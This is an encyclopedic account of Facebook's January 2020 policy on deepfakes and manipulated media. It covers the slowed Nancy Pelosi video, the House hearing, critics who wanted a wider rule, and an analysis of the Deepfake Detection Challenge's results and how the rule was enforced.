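# Facebook's January 2020 policy on deepfakes and manipulated media

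## What the January 2020 policy banned and what it left alone

On 6 January 2020 Monika Bickert, then Facebook's vice president for global policy management, announced in a blog post that the company would remove certain videos made or altered with artificial intelligence. The rule applied to both Facebook and Instagram, which Facebook owned. Two days later Bickert answered questions about it before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. A presidential election was ten months away, and Facebook had faced criticism since the previous May for leaving up a slowed-down video in which Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, seemed to slur her words.

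The rule banned some deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. It did not cover cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI, for example by slowing, cutting, looping or miscaptioning real footage. The rule was part of Facebook's Community Standards, its published rules on what people may post. It lasted until 2024, when the company, by then called Meta, began labeling manipulated media instead of removing it, after criticism from the Oversight Board. Meta funds the Board, but the Board runs independently, and only its rulings on individual posts bind the company, not its policy recommendations.

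### The conditions and the exceptions

The announcement, a long extract of which appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020), had two criteria joined by "and". They come apart into four conditions, and Facebook would remove a post under the rule only if all four held:

- The post was a video.
- Someone had edited or synthesised it, beyond adjustments for clarity or quality, in ways that an average person would not notice.
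- It would probably make viewers believe that its subject said words they did not say.
- It was the product of AI that merges, replaces or superimposes content onto a video, so that the result looks authentic.

The wording in the Community Standards, preserved in Meta's *Policy details* (2020), is close to the announcement's but clumsier. It attaches the AI condition to the phrase about misleading an average person, so read literally, the ban would apply only if viewers believed that AI had made the video. The announcement listed AI as a separate criterion, which is plainly what Facebook meant.

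The condition about words greatly narrowed the rule. Jan Schakowsky, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, asked at the hearing whether the rule left out videos in which only the image had changed. Bickert confirmed that it did, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Americans at Risk* (2021). The rule would therefore not have covered a convincing AI video of a politician silently pocketing a bribe. Danielle Citron, a law professor at Boston University who advised Facebook on the rule, told Business Insider that she would have liked it to cover invented actions too.

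Facebook also exempted parody and satire, and video "edited solely to omit or change the order of words". The second exemption would rarely have mattered, because most people who cut a speech use ordinary editing software, and the result would not have met the rule's AI condition anyway. It could change an outcome only if someone used AI for the cut, perhaps to smooth over the join. It is unclear what Facebook would have done with such a video, because the word "solely" appears in the announcement but not in the Community Standards text.

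### Five examples

| Example | A video with an edit most viewers would miss? | Invented words? | Made with AI? | Result under the 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' deepfake of Mark Zuckerberg, June 2019 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Stays up; Facebook classed it as satire |
| Slowed video of Nancy Pelosi, May 2019 | Yes, for many viewers | No | No | Stays up |
| Speech with words cut out | Often | Arguable | Usually not | Stays up; the exception for omitted words also applies |
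| AI video of an invented deed | Yes, if well made | No | Yes | Stays up unless it breaks another rule |
| Fake audio recording made with AI | No, because it is not a video | Yes | Yes | Stays up unless it breaks another rule |

The Zuckerberg video is the hard case. Two British artists, Bill Posters and Daniel Howe, made it for an installation called *Spectre*, and Posters put it on Instagram on 7 June 2019. *Zuckerberg video about ‘billions of people’s stolen data’ is a deepfake* (Putterman, 2019), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes the method. The artists used a real 2017 clip of Facebook's chief executive and a video of a voice actor reading a script. Canny AI, an Israeli start-up, spent less than a day training its software on the two videos until it could reconstruct Zuckerberg's facial movements in time with the actor's speech. The finished video shows Zuckerberg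 under a CBS news banner, boasting of total control over the stolen data of billions of people.

The video clearly met two of the conditions, since the words were invented and the tool was AI. It is less clear that an average person would have missed the edit. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Putterman that it was "not a particularly good fake". The New York Times' *A Fake Zuckerberg Video Challenges Facebook’s Rules* (2019) called it easy to recognise as fake, partly because the voice sounded only slightly like Zuckerberg's. Facebook could have left the video up on that ground alone, but a spokesperson told Business Insider that it counted as satire.

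Newcomb (2020), in *Facebook Deepfake Video Ban May Set Off ‘Cat and Mouse’ Game*, observed that it was unclear what standards Facebook would use to decide whether a video was meant as satire. Britt Paris, an information scientist at Rutgers University, pointed out in Digital Trends' *Why a deepfake ban won’t solve Facebook’s real problems* (2020) that definitions of satire and parody vary around the world. PolitiFact had rated the Zuckerberg clip "Pants on Fire". This did not conflict with the satire exception, which protected a video from removal under the 2020 rule but not from fact-checking.

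The slowed Pelosi video was a much easier case. It met neither the AI condition nor the condition about invented words, since Pelosi had said everything in it, though at a faster speed. Some of the press attributed the video's staying up to the wrong clause. Owen (2020), writing for the journalism site Nieman Lab, quoted the policy's two exceptions and inferred from them that the video would be allowed. It was allowed, but slowing a speech doesn't omit or reorder words, so the video would have stayed up even without the exception for those edits. Facebook's own explanation, in HeraldLIVE's *Facebook spells out its new policy on deepfakes* (2020), was that it would remove only AI-generated videos of "people saying fictional things".

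A case from the Philippines does fit the exception. Someone spliced a speech by Senator Leila de Lima so that she seemed to admit to protecting the drug trade. In the original, Rappler reported, she was criticising the extrajudicial killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. It is debatable whether a confession assembled from a person's real words counts as "words that they did not say", but the exception meant that Facebook did not have to decide.

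### What could still happen to a video that passed

Facebook could still remove a video that the policy didn't cover if it broke another part of the Community Standards. Bickert's written statement, *Testimony of Monika Bickert* (2020), gives the example of a synthesised video of a naked celebrity, which would break the rules on nudity. Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the full committee, told the hearing that pornography made without the subject's consent was the most common use of deepfakes. Facebook also removed attempts to suppress voting or interfere with the census, and material spread by coordinated networks of fake accounts. These rules applied whether or not AI was involved.

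Facebook left other misleading videos to its fact-checkers. It had already extended its fact-checking programme to photos and videos (*Expanding Fact-Checking to Photos and Videos*, 2018), and by January 2020 the programme had more than 50 partner organisations working in over 40 languages, according to Bickert. The partners chose what to review, with some help from software that flagged likely falsehoods. The software could not tell true from false, but looked for signals such as user reports and comments expressing disbelief. A fact-checker might then trace the original footage with a reverse image search, use a video editing program to look for signs of manipulation, or ask technical experts.

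If fact-checkers rated a post false or partly false, Facebook showed it to fewer people in the News Feed and refused to run it as an advertisement. If they rated a video false, Facebook also covered it with a fact-check warning screen that people had to click through to watch. Facebook notified people who tried to share the post or had already shared it, and used software to search for copies of debunked stories. Pages that kept sharing false content were shown to fewer people, and after repeated offences they lost the ability to advertise or earn money on Facebook. People could dispute a rating directly with the fact-checker.

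All this depended on a fact-checker getting to the video in time. Rappler reported that the spliced de Lima speech had 2.8 million views and more than 88,000 shares before Facebook flagged it for checking. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked Bickert how long it took on average to act on a video after it was posted. She said that it depended and gave no figure. Another witness, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the big platforms, called the fact-checking services "massively understaffed". He gave no numbers, but his complaint is easy to believe because, according to Bickert, people shared hundreds of millions of pieces of content on Facebook every week.

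The 2020 rule covered political advertisements. On the first day, Facebook told a CNN reporter that politicians were exempt, then said it had made a mistake, according to Digital Trends. A spokesperson told Newcomb that the ban applied to advertisements "whether posted by a politician or anyone else". Facebook allowed politicians to make false claims in advertisements at the time, but the rule prohibited them from using banned deepfakes to do so.

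Facebook treated unpaid posts differently. According to a *Guardian* article extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook's new policy on misleading information excludes content posted by politician* (2020), Facebook had a separate policy of leaving up rule-breaking content that it judged newsworthy, and it automatically treated everything politicians posted as newsworthy. If this is right, a candidate who was not allowed to pay to promote a deepfake might have been able to post the same video for free.

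### Facebook's reasons

Bickert testified that deepfakes were "relatively rare on the internet" but warned that they posed a significant challenge as their use increased. The rule was therefore largely a precaution.

She also said that Facebook had consulted more than 50 experts with technical, legal, media, academic and other backgrounds. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness, who advised the company, told Business Insider that the policy was good but not enough. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher whom Facebook also consulted, called it "both too strong and too narrow" in a tweet that Digital Trends reproduced.

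Bickert also argued against removing every manipulated video that fact-checkers had rated false, because people would still find those videos elsewhere on the internet. By leaving them up with a label, Facebook would give viewers information that they might not get on another site. She called this approach "critical to our strategy" in *Facebook bans deepfake videos* (2020), from the *Philippine Star*, and said that the experts had specifically recommended it.

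This seems a reasonable case for labels, but it doesn't explain why Facebook removed deepfakes and labelled cheap fakes, because a deleted deepfake is also still available elsewhere. In the written testimony, Bickert came closest to an explanation by saying that the rule was for "the most sophisticated attempts to mislead people". That would justify the difference if viewers were much worse at spotting AI fakes than simpler ones, or if labels were less effective on AI fakes, but Bickert offered no evidence there for either claim.

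### Two exchanges at the hearing

Larry Bucshon, an Indiana Republican, asked how Facebook would determine whether a video misleads. Bickert answered that it would look at whether AI had changed the video in a way that "wouldn't be evident to the average person". Bucshon, who said he was playing devil's advocate, asked who the average person was. Bickert replied that these were exactly the questions Facebook had been discussing with its experts, and she did not define the term.

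The policy needed to define "average person", because that was the standard for whether an edit was hidden and, in the Community Standards text, for whether the video misled. Facebook had more than two billion users, who would not all recognise the same things. Someone who knows Zuckerberg's voice and has seen a James Bond film would probably recognise the artists' video of him as a joke within seconds, but someone who has never heard him speak and notices the news banner while scrolling might not.

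The other exchange concerned intent. Pallone paraphrased the rule as covering AI-manipulated videos "that are intended to mislead and are not parody or satire". Bickert replied, "Yes, that is right," but the policy's text does not mention intent. Near the end of the hearing Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, asked whether the focus should be a deepfake's intent or its subject matter. Bickert said that intent was often difficult to tell and that the definition focused more on the effects on the viewer.

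Her answer to Clarke fits the text better than the other reading, and the two lead to different decisions. Suppose a programmer posts a lifelike AI video of a senator as a technical demonstration, with no wish to fool anybody. Facebook would remove the video if it judged likely effect, but keep it if it judged intent. The decisions would be reversed for a malicious fake too crude to deceive anyone. The satire exception still made intent relevant, since it is hard to call a video satire without some view of what its maker was trying to do. The Week's *Facebook is cracking down on manipulated 'deepfake' videos* describes the Zuckerberg video that Facebook would leave online as one that "was deemed satire by its creator".

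## The slowed Nancy Pelosi video and the dispute over simple edits

On 22 May 2019 Nancy Pelosi spoke at a conference of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, about a meeting on infrastructure that President Trump had walked out of. A Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted roughly three minutes of the speech, slowed so that she seemed to slur her words. Many commenters called her drunk.

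Whoever made the clip slowed it to about 75 per cent of its original speed, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in The Independent's *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral*. That alone would have lowered Pelosi's voice by about five semitones, so the maker seems to have altered the pitch to make her sound more like herself. Some later reports misstated the figure. The Day's *Another fake Pelosi video goes viral on Facebook* described the speech as "slowed down 75 percent", which would have left it at a quarter of its normal speed.

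Valverde (2019), in the PolitiFact fact-check *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech*, showed several experts the Facebook clip and C-SPAN's footage of the event. Siwei Lyu of the University at Albany found signs that someone had stretched the audio. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University found duplicate frames in numbers and places that would be unlikely in an original video. Editing software often adds such frames to fill the extra time when it slows a video. The experts cautioned that intent was harder to prove, because bad streaming or encoding can also distort a recording. Politics WatchDog said that it had "never claimed that Speaker Pelosi was drunk".

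The post had 1.4 million views and 32,000 shares according to an early count in TribLive, and at least 2.4 million views and 47,000 shares by 24 May. Rudy Giuliani, Trump's personal lawyer, tweeted the clip and called Pelosi's speech pattern "bizarre", then deleted the tweet (Nichols, 2019). Trump tweeted a different video, a Fox Business montage of Pelosi stumbling over words at a news conference. Her office called that one doctored too, but Valverde compared it with other footage and found that nobody had altered her voice.

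### How the platforms responded in 2019

Facebook left the slowed video up. At least five of its fact-checking partners debunked it, according to Poynter (2019), and Facebook attached their articles, reduced the video's reach and notified people who had shared it. The company said it had no policy requiring posts to be true, TheJournal.ie reported. The fact-checks were easy to overlook. Mother Jones (2019) noted that they appeared beside the video, while most of the comments Facebook featured prominently underneath treated the video as real and attacked Pelosi.

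YouTube removed the video and deleted new copies as people uploaded them. The following February, YouTube (2020) set out its rule more fully, saying it would remove material "technically manipulated or doctored" in a misleading way if it might pose a serious risk of "egregious harm". The rule covered edits made with or without AI, but not clips that were merely taken out of context. Axios' *YouTube adjusts line on political misinformation* (2020) reported that the rule covered the slowed Pelosi video. This is a generous reading of "egregious harm", since YouTube's own example was a video doctored to make a government official appear dead.

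Twitter declined to comment and left copies of the video online. Its rules at the time allowed "inaccurate statements about an elected official" unless they involved election manipulation or voter suppression, according to IOL.

Bickert defended Facebook's decision on CNN, saying that people who viewed or shared the video were being told it was false. But Pelosi said she would no longer give Facebook the benefit of the doubt by assuming it spread false information "unwittingly", according to KSL TV's *Pelosi Slams Facebook For Not Removing Altered Video* (2019).

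A month later, at the Aspen Ideas Festival, Mark Zuckerberg admitted to an "execution mistake". He said Facebook's systems had taken more than a day to flag the video, and that fact-checkers had rated it within an hour of seeing it, Fox News reported. During the delay, the video got more distribution "than our policies should have allowed", he said, according to BNN Bloomberg.

Zuckerberg did not think the policy itself was wrong. He said a private company would go too far if it stopped people from saying things it considered factually incorrect. Abril (2019) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg* that he also wanted to avoid a definition so broad that Facebook would have to delete any video whose subject felt misrepresented, as people sometimes do by television news clips. But he wondered aloud whether deepfakes were a "completely different category" from ordinary false statements, which is how the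 January 2020 rule treated them.

### Critics who wanted a wider rule

The day after Facebook announced the rule, Pelosi's deputy chief of staff, Drew Hammill, tweeted that Facebook wanted people to blame video-editing technology when "the real problem is Facebook’s refusal to stop the spread of disinformation". Joe Biden's presidential campaign complained that the policy addressed "how professionally that disinformation is created" and missed how people used the platform to spread it, according to Newton's *Facebook’s deepfakes ban has some obvious workarounds*. Neera Tanden, who ran the think tank where Pelosi had given the speech, accused Facebook of focusing on "potential future harms" and ignoring the harm manipulated media had already caused.

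Facebook replied that it did act against cheap fakes, by labelling them and showing them to fewer people. Hyperallergic's *Critics Say Facebook's Measures to Limit Manipulated Videos Are Insufficient* set this reply beside Hammill's complaint. The reply is partly fair, because reducing a post's distribution is an attempt to stop its spread. But in the Pelosi case, Facebook began doing this only after the video had been shared without restriction for more than a day.

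Joan Donovan, who studied online manipulation at the Harvard Kennedy School, said at the 8 January hearing that if a post suddenly gained 500,000 views, perhaps the platform should check it without waiting for a complaint. The Pelosi video had nearly three times that many views at TribLive's early count.

*Facebook's ban on deepfakes a 'baby step' but won't eliminate disinformation* (Thorbecke, 2020) includes milder criticism from Dipayan Ghosh, a former privacy adviser at Facebook. He said the company deserved credit for being among the first to adopt a clear policy, but added that the policy might not cost it much business and that political advertising aimed at narrow groups of voters was a bigger problem.

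In her opening statement as chair of the hearing, Jan Schakowsky called the new policy "wholly inadequate" because it would have done nothing about the Pelosi video. She also said that the video had "prompted no action by the online platform", which was unfair to Facebook. When she asked Bickert about the video, Bickert conceded that the new policy would not cover it but said that Facebook's other misinformation policies would still apply.

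Schakowsky then said she did not understand why Facebook should treat fake audio differently from fake images, when both could mislead people and do serious harm. Bickert had already said that Facebook would still label a video as false information if it showed someone doing something they had not done. Her answer did not explain why such a video deserved milder treatment than one that showed someone saying something they had not said.

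Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, cited defamation law, which requires a public figure to prove "actual malice". He said some fakes looked malicious on their face and asked why Facebook didn't take down the Pelosi video. Bickert replied that Facebook wanted people to know how to assess something if it was going to be part of public debate.

Soto asked whether Facebook would now label the video false. "Yes. And it was labeled false," Bickert said, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript. She conceded that Facebook could have got the video to fact-checkers faster and that the label could have been clearer. She credited the new click-through screen to feedback from academics and civil society groups over the previous six months. For a video like Pelosi's, the real improvement since May 2019 was this screen, which Facebook could have introduced without banning any deepfakes.

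### Whether cheap fakes were the greater danger

Donovan testified that she and Britt Paris considered cheap fakes "a wider threat" than deepfakes. Her most recent example was a week-old clip of Biden that someone had cut so that he seemed to endorse a white supremacist talking point. She said millions of people had seen it. Platforms refused to remove it because the footage itself was unaltered.

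Other specialists agreed. Nina Jankowicz, who was about to publish a book on Russian disinformation, was "still more worried about cheap fakes than deep fakes", Newton reported. In InDaily's *Facebook to ban “deepfake” posts* (2020), Sam Gregory of Witness said that there "aren’t that many political deepfakes at the moment" and that videos shown without context or lightly edited were the bigger problem. Newton also cited a colleague's explanation that propagandists had shown little interest in deepfakes because an AI-altered video might trigger automated filters, while conventional editing would not.

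Facebook did not dispute any of this, and Bickert had called deepfakes rare. Critics concluded that Facebook should have started with cheap fakes, but Facebook thought its fact-checkers were already dealing with them.

The critics were probably right about the numbers in 2020, but the evidence was thin. Donovan's written evidence, *Statement of Joan Donovan* (2019), cites a report which found that 96 per cent of deepfakes were pornography, mostly targeting women. This means few deepfakes were political, but it doesn't show how many political cheap fakes there were, and no witness at the hearing gave a count. The cases themselves are perhaps better evidence. The videos people kept citing in this debate, of Pelosi appearing to slur her words and Biden appearing to make a racist remark, were both cheap fakes. The film director Jordan Peele made the political deepfake that Frank Pallone mentioned,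 in which Barack Obama appears to insult Trump.

No witness cited a test of whether simple edits deceive people as well as deepfakes do. Ben Nimmo, who studied disinformation at the Atlantic Council, argued that a fake "just has to be convincing enough", because some people will want to believe it and others will share it to suit their politics. Ferran, Gallagher and Parkinson (2019), in *Manipulated Nancy Pelosi video may be a sign of things to come*, quoted him in the week the slowed video spread. The comments calling Pelosi drunk fit his argument, but they are weak evidence of deception, since some commenters may have disliked her enough to say the same under an unaltered video.

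The argument from numbers also depended on the technology of the time. Paris told Digital Trends that most deepfakes were still very hard for ordinary people to make. AI video has since become cheap and realistic, so the balance of 2020 may no longer hold. Schakowsky's objection does not depend on which kind of video is more common, because she was asking why two equally misleading videos should be treated differently. The Oversight Board later agreed with her that the technique should not matter.

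### The worry about judging truth

Republicans at the hearing were more worried that Facebook would remove too much. Larry Bucshon objected to making technology companies "the adjudicators of ‘truth’", since they might censor people for disagreeing with mainstream opinion. Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the remedy for misinformation was "more transparency, more sources, more speech, not less".

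Greg Walden of Oregon, the senior Republican on the full committee, sympathised with the companies. He said members of Congress yelled at them both for taking down things the members liked and for leaving up things the members didn't like.

Bickert told Rodgers that Facebook was "very much a platform for free expression" and that this was one reason it worked with outside fact-checkers. This spared Facebook from deciding what was true, though it still chose what to do with posts they rated false. Facebook gave no reason for the AI condition, but a *Guardian* article extracted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces new policy on deepfakes & other manipulated media* (2020) suggested that it was probably also meant to avoid subjective decisions about intent or truth.

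This worry applies much less to the slowed Pelosi video than to some other edits. Anyone can confirm that the clip runs too slowly by timing it against the C-SPAN footage, whatever they think of Pelosi. By contrast, every moment in the Fox Business montage was genuine, and critics objected to what the editor left out. News programmes make such choices every day, and a company that removed videos for selective editing would soon have to decide what counts as a fair summary. Facebook could have banned deceptive changes of speed without banning selective editing, which is roughly the distinction YouTube's rule made.

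### Two more Pelosi videos in 2020

A harder case came up in February, after Pelosi tore up her copy of Trump's State of the Union address. Trump tweeted a five-minute video made by part of the conservative group Turning Point USA, according to CBS News' *Facebook and Twitter refuse to take down edited video of Nancy Pelosi*. It cut back and forth between Trump honouring guests, including a retired Tuskegee Airman, and Pelosi ripping the pages, which she had done only after the speech was over. The video had more than 11 million views by the time FactCheck.org published *Trump’s Misleading Post on Pelosi Ripping Up SOTU Address*.

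Pelosi's office asked Facebook and Twitter to remove the video, and both refused. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, asked Hammill on Twitter whether he was suggesting that Trump had not made the remarks or that Pelosi had not ripped the speech. Stone later said that whether the events had really happened was "a key element of our policy", the Daily Dot reported. According to *Video of Pelosi tearing up Trump speech brings renewed attention to ‘cheapfakes’* (Lerman, 2020), he said the video would have needed more advanced technology, and possibly invented words, to qualify for removal.

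Stone described the rule correctly but avoided the complaint, which was about the timing. YouTube had removed the slowed video in 2019 but, according to Input, told reporters that this one broke no rule. That fits YouTube's exception for clips taken out of context.

Twitter had announced its own rule only days earlier, in a blog post by Roth and Achuthan. The rule covered "synthetic and manipulated media", whatever tool people had used to make it. From 5 March, Twitter might label such a tweet, warn people before they shared it, make it less visible or link to an explanation, and in most cases it would do all four. A spokeswoman said Twitter would then start labelling heavily edited videos like the one Trump had posted.

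Twitter's rule was much broader than Facebook's ban, but Facebook labelled cheap fakes too. The main difference in how they treated these videos was that Twitter's own staff would decide which ones to label, whereas Facebook waited for an outside organisation to rate them.

That wait mattered again in the summer, when another slowed video of Pelosi, made from a news conference of 20 May 2020, spread on Facebook. The video, captioned "I bet this gets taken down!", stayed up. Lead Stories, one of Facebook's fact-checking partners, rated it "partly false" on 2 August. Facebook then put it behind a screen like the one Bickert had described to Soto and alerted people who had already shared it.

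By that Monday, people had shared the video more than 91,000 times, nearly double Valverde's count for the 2019 video. It is not clear how long the fact-check took. The Day reported that a user had posted the video on Thursday evening, which would make the delay nearly three days. In the Lead Stories fact-check, *Video Does NOT Show Nancy Pelosi 'Blowed Out Of Her Mind'*, Duke (2020) traced the claim to a post of 1 August, a day before the rating. Even if the 1 August date is right, Facebook had hardly improved on 2019, when Zuckerberg called a delay of just over a day a mistake.

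## The Deepfake Detection Challenge and the problem of finding banned videos

The 2020 rule covered only videos made with AI. To enforce it, Facebook had to find those videos among the millions of photos and videos people shared every day and conclude that AI had made them. In her written testimony to Congress, Bickert said that researchers still lacked good data for detection work. She presented the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest Facebook and its partners had opened the previous month, as the way to produce "technology that everyone can use".

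The contest only loosely matched the rule. Facebook's researchers described it in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020), where they defined a deepfake as a video with a face swapped by a deep neural network. They also replaced the voices in some clips but did not count this as a deepfake. A clip with a real face and an AI-made voice therefore counted as genuine in the contest, although a fake voice is an obvious way to make someone appear to say something they never said.

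The organisers also counted cheap fakes as genuine. They changed the frame rate of some clips to make the test harder, and a detector lost marks if this led it to mistake a genuine clip for a deepfake. A perfect entry would therefore have classified the slowed Pelosi video as genuine.

### How the contest worked

Facebook announced the contest in September 2019 with Microsoft, academics from eight universities and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of technology companies and civil society groups. Amazon's cloud business, the BBC and Witness also took part. The prizes totaled $1 million, half of it for the winner. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, put the company's contribution at roughly $10 million, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy*.

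Many earlier collections of deepfakes used footage of people who had not agreed to it. Facebook instead paid 3,426 actors to talk on camera in ordinary indoor and outdoor settings, and used 960 of them in the finished dataset. It made most of the fakes with an autoencoder, the method behind popular free face-swapping software. One part of the program, the encoder, learns to reduce both people's faces to shared features such as pose and lighting. Two decoders, one for each person, learn to rebuild that person's face from those features. Running a frame of the first person through the encoder and then the second person's decoder produces the second person's face with the first person's expression.

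On 11 December 2019, entrants received about 115,000 ten-second clips, most of them fakes, to train their software on. They could follow their progress on a public leaderboard run by the competition site Kaggle, which scored their software on another 4,000 clips that Facebook had made in the same way.

The winners were decided by a black-box test set of 10,000 clips, for which entrants submitted their code and the organisers ran it. Half the clips in each test were deepfakes. The main difference was that half of the black-box clips, both fake and genuine, came from the internet. The organisers also included makeup tutorials and other genuine footage likely to confuse a detector, and added dog masks and flower crowns to some faces.

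### The results and what they measured

Entrants submitted 35,109 models before the contest closed on 31 March 2020. Albumentations' *Deepfake Detection Challenge*, a page about the competition, lists 2,904 people in 2,114 teams. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) refers to the 2,114 teams as "participants".

The best model on the public leaderboard scored 82.56 per cent. Selim Seferbekov, a machine learning engineer at the mapping company Mapbox, won on the black-box test set with 65.18 per cent. He had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the runner-up had ranked 37th.

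Two teams had finished above Seferbekov in the preliminary standings, but Facebook disqualified them for using outside data that the rules did not allow. One of them, All Faces Are Real, had gathered faces from YouTube videos whose licence permitted reuse. According to Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020), the team complained that Facebook had asked for permission from each person shown. Seferbekov's score was therefore the best only among eligible entries, though Facebook said that nobody reached 70 per cent.

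The organisers ranked entries by log loss, which rewards confidence in correct answers and heavily penalises confidence in wrong ones. For each video, the detector gives a probability *p* that the video is a deepfake. The penalty is −ln *p* if the video is a deepfake and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is genuine, and the score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that puts 99 per cent on the right answer gets a penalty of 0.01, compared with 4.6 for putting 99 per cent on the wrong one. Answering 50 per cent for every video gives a score of 0.693. Seferbekov scored 0.42798, while about 40 per cent of submissions did worse than 0.69.

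Meta's results page calls the 65.18 per cent "accuracy", while Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) calls it "average precision", a measure of how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine videos. It is almost certainly neither. Facebook seems to have converted the log loss of 0.42798 into a percentage, since *e* raised to the power −0.42798 is 0.6518. The result is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the detector gave to the right answers, which is the 10,000th root of the product of all 10,000 probabilities.

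This can be very different from the share of videos that a detector classifies correctly. A detector that gave the right answer a probability of 65.18 per cent every time would get Seferbekov's score while classifying every video correctly. One that always gave its answer a probability of 99 per cent would get about the same score if 91 per cent of its answers were right.

Other evidence supports this. Dolhansky and colleagues give no overall accuracy figure, but they report a best average precision of 0.753 on the internet videos alone. It would be odd if the winner's accuracy were only 0.65 on a set that also included the much easier contest-made videos. Schroepfer told reporters that the first entries had "basically 50% accuracy", the figure that a log loss of 0.693 converts to.

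*Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes* (Kahn, 2020) reported that the best algorithm was right "just 65% of the time". Its true accuracy was probably higher, because a few confident mistakes can greatly increase log loss, but Kahn's was a natural reading of Facebook's wording.

### Why scores fell on unfamiliar videos

Dolhansky and colleagues also give the winner's log loss separately for each half of the black-box test set. The percentages below follow the conversion from log loss that Facebook appears to have used, and the public leaderboard's log loss is calculated from its percentage by reversing that conversion.

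| Detector and test | Log loss | Converted to a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, public leaderboard | about 0.192 | 82.56% |
| Seferbekov, black-box test set | 0.428 | 65.18% |
| Seferbekov, contest-made half | 0.198 | 82.0% |
| Seferbekov, internet half | 0.661 | 51.7% |
| Answering 50% every time | 0.693 | 50% |

On the half of the test videos made for the contest, Seferbekov's model did about as well as the best model had done on the public test set, despite the new face filters. Nearly all of the drop in performance came from the internet videos, where the model scored only slightly better than a guess of 50 per cent for every video.

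This is probably because a detector learns whatever separates the fakes in its training data from the genuine clips. Some of those differences will be specific to the software that made the fakes, or to the way Facebook blended the new faces into the footage. A fake made with other tools may have none of them. Several of the top teams hid parts of the faces during training so that their models would not depend on one region, but this didn't solve the problem.

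The models still did better than guessing on the internet videos, where the best had an AUC of 0.734. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine video, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The models' log losses were nevertheless close to 0.693, which suggests that they were overconfident as well as often wrong.

### Rare fakes and false alarms

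A detector that checked every upload would face a further problem, because almost all the videos would be genuine. Half of the contest's test videos were deepfakes, but Dolhansky and colleagues warned that the real proportion might be less than one in a million.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1 video in 10,000 is a deepfake, and that a good detector catches 90 per cent of deepfakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine videos. A million videos would contain 100 deepfakes, and the detector would catch 90 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine videos, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags would be correct. On a test set like the contest's, with equal numbers of fake and genuine videos, about 99 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct.

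Dolhansky and colleagues proposed a measure that allows for this, called weighted precision:

weighted precision = TP / (TP + α × FP)

TP is the number of deepfakes caught, FP is the number of genuine videos flagged, and α is the ratio of genuine videos to deepfakes in real traffic divided by the same ratio in the test set. In the invented example, α is 9,999, which lowers the 99 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The researchers used an α of only 100 for the contest entries, and precision still dropped steeply as the models flagged more videos.

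If Facebook had let the detector in this example delete videos automatically, it would have removed about 111 genuine videos for every deepfake. But Facebook could have used the same detector to choose videos for people to check, since 10,000 videos are far easier to review than a million. Schroepfer similarly told Kahn that even an imperfect system could ease the burden on human reviewers and deter less skilled forgers.

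He also said that deepfakes were "not currently a big issue" on Facebook and that he wanted to be prepared. Facebook would borrow ideas from Seferbekov's model but would not run the same software, partly to keep people from working out how to trick it. The contest required Seferbekov to publish his code, so forgers could study it too. The Partnership on AI's *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge* recommended giving journalists and fact-checkers more access to detection tools while keeping them away from forgers. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with Bickert's hope for technology that everyone could use.

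### How Facebook enforced the rule

Facebook published little about how it applied the rule. The fullest account is in the Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), for which Meta answered written questions. Meta said it looked for unnatural facial movements, odd pixelation when a head turned, and mouth movements out of sync with the sound. It also checked captions for disclaimers, such as a statement that the video was made with AI. It assumed that clips of impossible events, such as a person surfing on the moon, would not mislead anyone.

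Meta used these signs to judge whether a video would mislead an average person, so an obvious flaw counted in favour of leaving it up. The flaws that help reviewers recognise a deepfake therefore also make it less likely to break the rule, and the videos the rule was meant for have few visible flaws.

Detection software might not have helped much. *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022) tested 15,016 people and found ordinary viewers about as accurate as the leading detection model, though the viewers and the model made different mistakes. People who could see the model's prediction were more accurate than people or the model alone, but a wrong prediction often made them less accurate.

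It is not clear who at Meta made these decisions. According to one of the two published versions of the rule, enforcing it required "additional information and/or context". The Oversight Board had learned in earlier cases that only specialist teams, not the reviewers who handle most reports, applied rules with this phrase. The other version omitted the phrase, and the Board asked Meta to say publicly which version was right. If only specialists could apply the rule, a deepfake would have stayed up until someone passed it to them.

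Meta also told the Board that the rule had covered only invented words because, in 2020, people considered videos involving speech the most misleading and the easiest to detect reliably. This is a better explanation than Bickert gave at the hearing, but the contest results five months later suggested that detection was less reliable than Meta's explanation implied.

Meta does not appear to have published a count of videos removed under the rule. It reported removing about 140,000 pieces of misinformation from Facebook and 6,900 from Instagram in the European Union in the first half of 2023, according to Azernews' *Meta removes 45,000 pieces of content from FB Italy in H1* (2023). Those removals were for harmful health claims and for interference with voting or a census, so the figures don't show how often Meta used the 2020 rule.

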